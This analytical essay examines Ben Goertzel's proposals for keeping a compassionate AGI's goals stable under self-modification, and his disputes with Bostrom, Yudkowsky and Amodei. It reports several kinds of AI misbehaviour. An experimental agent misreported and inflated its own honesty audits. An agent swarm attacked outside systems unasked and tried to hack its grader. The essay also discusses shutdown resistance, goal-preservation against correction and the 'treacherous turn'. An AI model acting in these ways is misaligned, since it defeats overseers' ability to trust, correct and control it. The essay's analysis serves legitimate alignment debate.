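Each change in the AGI's goals should be less than a fixed fraction *r* of the previous one. If the first change has size 0.1 and *r* is 0.5, the following changes are smaller than 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and the total drift stays below 0.2.

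The other type, moderated goal evolution, lets the goals keep changing but controls the pace. In one version, the AGI estimates how much its goals could plausibly vary over a period and steers that amount toward a target. In another, it keeps each change below a cap. The cap doesn't limit the total change, so at 0.01 per step, the weight on compassion could fall from 1 to 0 in a hundred steps, none of which would look alarming. Goertzel accepts some of this risk because he doesn't want to lock in the values of 2026.

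### The fixed-point argument

Goertzel uses theorems about fixed points to argue that metagoals would work. A fixed point is a state that a process leaves unchanged. He represents the AGI as a probability distribution over all the states it might be in, and uses *F* for the process that turns this distribution into the next one. A fixed point of *F* is a steady pattern of behaviour. The AGI might still learn and act unpredictably, but the way it balanced self-modification against keeping its goals would stay statistically the same over time.

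Goertzel uses the Contraction Mapping Theorem to argue for goal stability. If *F* always brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed ratio, then it has exactly one fixed point, and applying *F* repeatedly leads there from any starting point. Goertzel argues that the metagoal would make *F* behave this way on average. Because random events would keep disturbing the AGI, its goals would settle into small, continuing fluctuations.

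Goertzel's method for moderated goal evolution in AGIs with plentiful computing power is based on Schauder's theorem, which guarantees at least one fixed point if three conditions hold. *F* must be continuous, so that small changes in the AGI now make only small changes in its probable behaviour later. The possible states must form a compact set, which Goertzel thinks limits on hardware could ensure for a long time. The set must also be convex, so that a blend of two workable states is also workable. The AGI would try to maintain these conditions by simulating possible changes to itself and choosing among them. The theorem allows for many fixed points and does not determine whether any of them is compassionate.

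The argument from contraction has a gap. The metagoal makes one AGI's successive changes shrink, but the theorem requires different starting points to converge. A kind AGI and a cruel one could both stop changing and remain as far apart as before. Goertzel lists seven ways his argument might fail, and one is that the system might have several stable states. The metagoal might also be too weak, or a rare shock might overwhelm it.

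Goertzel also lists a poor choice of *d* as a possible failure. This is a particular danger for compassion, since a measure that tracked only the goal's wording would not detect a change in what the AGI took the goal to require. In the most flexible version, the AGI gradually revises *d* as well. Goertzel calls the analysis semi-formal and only sketches the proofs. He hopes to influence how an AGI develops but cannot guarantee it.

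An invented example, not Goertzel's, shows why it matters that a system can have several stable conditions. Suppose an AGI gives compassion a weight *c*, from 0 to 1, and *c* becomes 3c² − 2c³ each time the AGI revises itself. An AGI that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.648, 0.716, 0.803 and on toward 1. One that starts at 0.4 goes to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197 and on toward 0. Both end up very stable, and their direction depends on whether they started above or below 0.5.

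With the goal-stability metagoal added and *r* at 0.5, the first change is 0.048 in either direction, so all the changes together total less than 0.096. The better AGI stays below 0.7 and the worse one above 0.3. The metagoal has kept the worse AGI from becoming heartless, but it would limit improvement just as much, so it preserves a bad start as well as a good one.

Goertzel acknowledged to Shapira that his mathematics covers only an AGI that is already compassionate and has the right architecture. He thinks an AGI that starts out nasty might turn kind, but he hasn't found even "a rigorous just-so story" in which it probably would.

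He also conceded that the argument works best for systems with very large resources. A superintelligence could simulate the consequences of a change to its own code before making it. An AGI at about the human level would find this much harder, and he hasn't found a way to prove that its goals would last. He thinks the main obstacle is that nobody has a workable formal model of the human world to use in such a proof. His mathematics is therefore weakest for the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence, which is the stage that worries him most.

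### Goals that survive damage

An AGI's goals could also change by accident, through damage or forgetting. Goertzel extended his approach to these cases in *Goals That Grow Back*, written as the AGI-26 conference opened in summer 2026. He argued that a mind fully possesses a goal only if the goal would grow back after someone deleted the statement of it. For example, a person's honesty rests on memories, habits and relationships that could rebuild it, not on one sentence stored in the brain.

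He proposed testing this on copies of an agent. Researchers would delete a goal or cut its links to action, then measure whether it returned and how quickly. They could use the results to decide how much repair time the agent needs between self-modifications. If repair undoes more drift than each round of changes and damage adds, the total drift stays below a fixed limit. Otherwise, the goal can disappear even though every step looks fine.

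Goertzel said the experiments would come soon. They could show how persistent a value is, but not whether it should persist. A reader commented on the post that the system might treat a justified correction as damage and restore the old goal. Its teachers might then find it very hard to undo a mistake they had made.

### What has happened with OmegaClaw

Goertzel's group has already seen self-modification go wrong with the experimental agent OmegaClaw. He told Shapira that it tries to do what people want but sometimes completely misreads a request and does the wrong thing. It has also occasionally rewritten its own code so that it no longer worked. The group used to let OmegaClaw change the running system directly, but now the agent clones itself and tries changes on the clone first.

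Testing a change on a clone is a sensible way to find out whether it would crash the agent. The test is less likely to reveal that a change makes the agent slightly less considerate, because the clone would still run normally. Someone would have to test for that specifically, and the agent's own opinion might not help much.

Goertzel gives an example of this in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*. His colleague Patrick Hammer had asked Max Botnick, the first OmegaClaw agent, to audit seven of its beliefs about itself. The agent later reported that five of them had been inflated, and that it had noticed this only after another colleague challenged it. In a later message, it said the colleague had caught two, so its account of its own honesty was inconsistent.

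The agent made good use of the episode. Goertzel had produced a mathematical paper on honesty with the help of language models, and the agent objected that a penalty can't deter dishonesty the system can't detect in itself. Goertzel agreed and revised the paper to require scheduled audits, which would compare beliefs from different parts of the agent's memory whether or not the agent suspected a problem. According to the post's subtitle, the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly", but after the revision the agent said that the software it had built for such audits was dormant.

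The same weakness would affect a metagoal, which relies on the AGI to measure how much its goals have changed. An AGI that misjudges its own beliefs could also wrongly conclude that its compassion was intact.

None of these episodes tested the planned compassionate goal system, which Goertzel expected to start experimenting with in autumn 2026. In *Goals That Grow Back*, he describes OmegaClaw agents working on how they pursue and update their goals but reports no test of whether they had become more compassionate. It is unclear whether the group has since added the system or, if so, what effect it had.

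## Where he disagrees with other accounts of alignment

Goertzel thinks people can shape an AGI's values well enough by building and raising it with care. Yudkowsky thinks very few sets of values would be good enough, and that a superintelligence with any others will probably destroy us. Most versions of this argument depend on two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, and he saw nothing in that skill that determines what the end should be. On his view, a very intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.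 He allowed a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind couldn't hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand can't finish if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would then no longer be trying to count the sand. More energy and equipment would help it too, including some that people are already using.

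Together, the theses suggest that a machine could do people great harm without any ill will toward them. Yudkowsky thinks this would probably happen. He argues that human values are intricate, so a mind that picked up most of them but missed a few could still produce a world nobody would want, and people might get no second chance to correct it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares limit the prediction to a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Goertzel accused them of treating beneficial AGI as impossible, but one of his readers pointed out that this isn't quite their claim.

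### Possible minds and likely ones

In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the strong form of the argument, which is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to it, will very probably cause human extinction. He accepted that this could happen, but objected that people at the institute kept moving from "could" to "almost certainly will" without an argument.

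Goertzel (2015) made a similar complaint about the orthogonality thesis in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's 2014 book of that name. He focused on the words "in principle". According to classical thermodynamics, he wrote, your head could in principle turn into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about it. He wanted to know which goals very intelligent minds are likely to have in the actual universe.

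Bostrom had already conceded some of this. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, he explained that the thesis was about logical possibility and didn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. He also wrote that if designers managed to engineer an AI's goals, they could predict what it would pursue. The thesis therefore means we can't count on a machine becoming good just by becoming clever, but it provides no estimate of how many machines will turn out badly.

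Shapira got Goertzel to separate these issues in their 2026 debate. Goertzel had just called the thesis "very dishonest and misleading", yet he agreed that some possible AI probably combines great intelligence with repugnant values. He was less sure whether such AIs make up a large share of the possible ones. Both men thought the important question was whether people will build one.

Goertzel believes his opponents keep avoiding that issue by talking about random minds. He described a typical exchange in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a written debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director. In 2010 Muehlhauser's colleague Anna Salamon spoke to a class that Goertzel and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. She said that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When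 Goertzel asked why, she said that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would have practically no chance of being friendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and she fell back on saying that the risk wasn't zero. In the dialogue, Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

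Goertzel was right about random minds, but a process can be far from random and still miss what its designers wanted. Evolution, for example, selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people now use contraception. Careful teaching would rule out an AGI that counted sand and ignored its teachers from the first day, but it might not rule out one that had learned to love praise, or one whose idea of kindness made sense only in situations like its lessons. Yudkowsky's argument still holds if near misses like these are common and disastrous, but neither side has shown how common they would be.

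The two sides are also closer than they sound. In the 2015 review, Goertzel tended to agree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that a human-level AGI with friendly goals would probably stop pursuing them if it could modify itself freely. He partly agreed that its later goals would have little to do with human values. But he disagreed that this would probably kill everyone, since a vastly superior mind might go elsewhere and leave us alone. By 2026 he was telling Shapira that a well-designed AGI would likely stay beneficial as it improved itself. This much more reassuring position depends heavily on his fixed-point argument.

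### Minds that outgrow their goals

Goertzel also thinks that Bostrom and Yudkowsky have the wrong picture of a mind. They usually describe an agent that chooses the actions that best achieve a fixed goal. He prefers the theory of open-ended intelligence developed by David Weinbaum, known as Weaver, and Viktoras Veitas. In this theory, intelligence is a process in which many different parts interact, become better coordinated and form new wholes, without anyone setting a goal in advance. Weinbaum and Veitas see it in brains, beehives, slime moulds and human societies. As Goertzel explained it to Shapira, such a system balances the same two drives as MetaMo: individuation, which keeps it going as a distinct system, and self-transcendence, which makes it grow into something new.

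A six-year-old who loves dinosaurs usually grows up to be interested in other things, rather than becoming extremely efficient at collecting toy dinosaurs. Goertzel calls this development, and he thinks an AGI that always maximised its original goals would be incapable of it. He admits that a mathematician might be able to describe any finite system as maximising something, but he compares this to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers needed to explain the planets' movements around the Earth. Even OpenCog, which he designed around explicit goals, is only guided by them, because other processes also affect what it does and can change the goals. He expects a superintelligence to leave its first goals behind once they have helped it develop.

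This is a plausible description of people, and it makes a single-minded sand counter seem less likely. It is less reassuring about danger, because people with shifting mixtures of aims have wiped out many species. Shapira expects AIs to get rapidly better at achieving their aims, and he points out that because everyone shares one world, one agent's success can be another's loss. Goertzel called this view "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe". He thought even an early superintelligence would probably find goals and resources silly things to care about. He may be right, but in 2015 he had mocked Bostrom for making just this sort of prediction, comparing him to a dog who assumes that super-dogs will mainly want sex, meat and running around in fields.

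Goertzel replies to the instrumental convergence thesis that self-preservation matters to creatures that evolved as separate individuals and compete for resources, and a superintelligence might not be like that. Even in a contest between superintelligences, he suggested, the winners might be those that have no attachment to their old identity or goals and are willing to build successors quite unlike themselves. This is a reasonable answer to AI researcher Steve Omohundro's earlier version of the thesis, which Goertzel read as depending on competition. But Bostrom's version doesn't require competitors. An AGI that was alone in the world and wanted to teach every child to read would have a reason to stay switched on until it had finished.

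The suggestion about successors is also a problem for Goertzel's own plan. If the most powerful AGIs are the ones least attached to their goals, they could discard compassion as easily as the goal of counting sand. He has to explain why minds that outgrow stupid goals would keep good ones. Bostrom's argument is more helpful to him on this point, since it gives a compassionate AGI a reason to protect its compassion.

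### Whether intelligence brings compassion

Goertzel argues that some goals suit intelligent minds better than others. He told Muehlhauser that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standards of someone with other goals. Goertzel then roughly defined a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it interacted freely with the universe and could revise its goals. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument that the Mickey Mouse goal fits this definition.

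In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel wrote that mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and also tend to be warmer and more compassionate. He argued that humans have broader compassion than most other mammals because their intelligence lets them empathise with creatures unlike themselves.

Many species are awkward cases. Octopuses are clever but mostly solitary, and they sometimes eat one another. Crocodiles are reptiles, but mothers guard their nests and carry their hatchlings to water. Chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring groups, while bonobos, which are about as intelligent, are far more peaceful with strangers. Humans may have the broadest compassion of any animal, but they also kill tens of billions of land animals a year for food.

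Parental care explains the contrast between mammals and reptiles at least as well as intelligence does. Mammals have to feed their young, and many live in groups where getting along benefits them. Bostrom noted that an intelligent alien that had evolved might care about its offspring or companions, but that an artificial mind need not care about either. An AGI could therefore match or far exceed a mammal's intelligence without the evolutionary history that made mammals caring.

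In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) borrowed the biologist E. O. Wilson's idea that selection between individuals produces tigers, selection between groups produces ants, and a mixture of the two produces humans. On this account, the ants, which sacrifice themselves for others, are much less intelligent than the tigers.

Intelligence helps a mind understand what others feel, but a con artist needs that understanding as much as a nurse does. Something other than intelligence must therefore determine whether a mind uses that understanding to help people or exploit them.

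Goertzel is also optimistic about goodness more broadly. In July 2023, he published *Why the Good Guys Will Usually Win*, a post he subtitled a sketch of an argument. In support of a similar view, he told Shapira that agents that share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents that compete and hide things from one another, so he expects superintelligences to cooperate.

AI agents might cooperate with one another and still treat everyone else badly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm worried Amodei partly because its members were so devoted to it.

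Goertzel's proposal needs only the claim that greater intelligence won't erode compassion, and none of the animal examples refutes that. It doesn't need the stronger claim that intelligence produces compassion. If that were true, building compassion into an AGI and then teaching it would be mostly unnecessary, and Goertzel has admitted that he can't show that a nasty AGI would turn kind.

### Proofs and rigid specifications

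Some researchers want to prove mathematically that an AI is safe rather than rely on it to learn good values through experience. Goertzel responded to one such plan, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in a May 2024 post called *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*. The paper, by David Dalrymple (known as Davidad) and many colleagues, proposes that developers write a mathematical model of the part of the world an AI affects and a precise statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then check that the AI stays within those limits, ideally by producing a proof. The attraction is that a proof covers every situation in the model, including those that testers wouldn't think to try.

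In his 2015 review, Goertzel gives several reasons to distrust such guarantees. He doubts that goals control a real mind closely enough for a guarantee about its goals to guarantee its behavior. A self-improving AGI would also encounter things its designers couldn't have imagined, and their proof would depend on their own understanding of the world. He also worries about who would get to do the work. Bostrom had described an international project whose scientists might have to live in isolation, with a single vetted channel to the outside. Goertzel quotes the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called such an arrangement "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the few people in charge.

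These are good objections to a proof that a superintelligence will be kind to people forever. They have less force against a proof that a program running a chemical plant will never let the pressure exceed a limit, because engineers can define a pressure limit without defining human happiness. Dalrymple's approach could be useful for jobs like that even if nobody extends it to compassion. It also doesn't have to put an elite in charge, because outsiders can check a published proof, much as they can inspect the open code that Goertzel favours.

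Goertzel often contrasts rearing an AGI with writing down its goals and locking them in, but the leading companies don't set goals that way today. They train a language model on an enormous amount of text, then adjust its behaviour with examples, ratings and written principles. Anthropic, for instance, has a constitution that explains how its model Claude should act and why. Yudkowsky and Soares have the opposite complaint, that companies grow these systems when they should craft them. The companies' methods therefore have a good deal in common with Goertzel's. The main differences are that their models lack the explicit goal system he wants and that the companies do most of the teaching before a model starts work.

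### What training language models shows

Goertzel claimed in 2025 that language models already show that intelligence and values aren't orthogonal. He added that people's ability to influence the models through training "hints that value learning is tractable". The second claim weakens the first. If developers can train equally capable models to be considerate or callous, the values come from the training rather than the intelligence, which is close to what Bostrom said. The second claim is more useful to Goertzel as a hint that models can learn values, but training may make a model kind only in the situations it covers, and a model that had learned kindness would be kind in other situations too.

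The swarm that worried Amodei is a bad sign. Besides attacking outside targets, the agents tried to hack into the grader evaluating their performance. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents show that developers can train a model, put it to work and still have it do harmful things nobody asked for, though they don't show that a model can't learn good values.

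Goertzel could fairly reply that nobody built or raised these models in the way he recommends, so neither their failures nor their successes are evidence about his architecture.

In the 2015 review, Goertzel suggested a more direct test of rearing, based on what Bostrom called a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. Goertzel thought researchers could study such turns in simulations and in AIs below human intelligence, and see whether a good relationship between an AI and its makers made them less likely. However, an AI clever enough to wait until it was strong might behave well throughout the experiment.

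### The proposed slowdown

In September 2026, Amodei argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models to allow time for alignment research. He said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because studying alignment in such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considered models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thought another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

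He had changed his mind for two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which he feared could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the swarm of agents, because he worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, using a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company with employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, though he didn't propose to stop training models. Governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal.

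Goertzel answered within days. He granted that there were real risks and that much of what the companies' leaders said was reasonable. But he thought their sincere worry was "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and with elitism. He used the concept of open-ended intelligence to explain this, arguing that evil happens to a person, company or country when individuation or self-transcendence goes out of balance, usually in a struggle over limited resources. He said it had happened to him more than once. The year before, he had warned that fear of AGI could drive its development underground, or lead to regulation that hands control to a small elite.

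Dave Karpf shared Goertzel's suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubted that the industry should police itself. Karpf sees regulation as a way to change companies' incentives, whereas Goertzel puts more faith in having many independent builders.

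Mixed motives are a good reason to want outsiders to enforce a slowdown, but they don't show that a slowdown would fail. Goertzel has a stake as well. When Shapira asked him what he would do with a dial that could make every research group's breakthroughs arrive twice as fast, he said he would turn it up, partly because he expected his own group to reach AGI first, a reason any of his competitors could also give.

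Goertzel has a more serious argument about the harm done by waiting. In 2010 he wrote that people who hold back beneficial AGI over speculative concerns are "killing my grandma", because AGI could cure diseases. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, also feels this harm. He accepts some delay because he thinks it would make the cures more likely to arrive without a catastrophe.

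Goertzel's advice also partly supports Amodei's main worry. The nine recommendations he wrote with Pitt include both building AGI soon and keeping its early self-improvement slow. A slowdown limited to the largest companies might suit him, since it would give a smaller project such as Hyperon time to catch up. Rules that covered everyone would be harder for him to accept, because they would also bind the independent groups he trusts more.

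In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposes principles for legislation, Amodei writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Goertzel has made much the same point since his arguments about random minds, but he doesn't want a few large companies making those choices.
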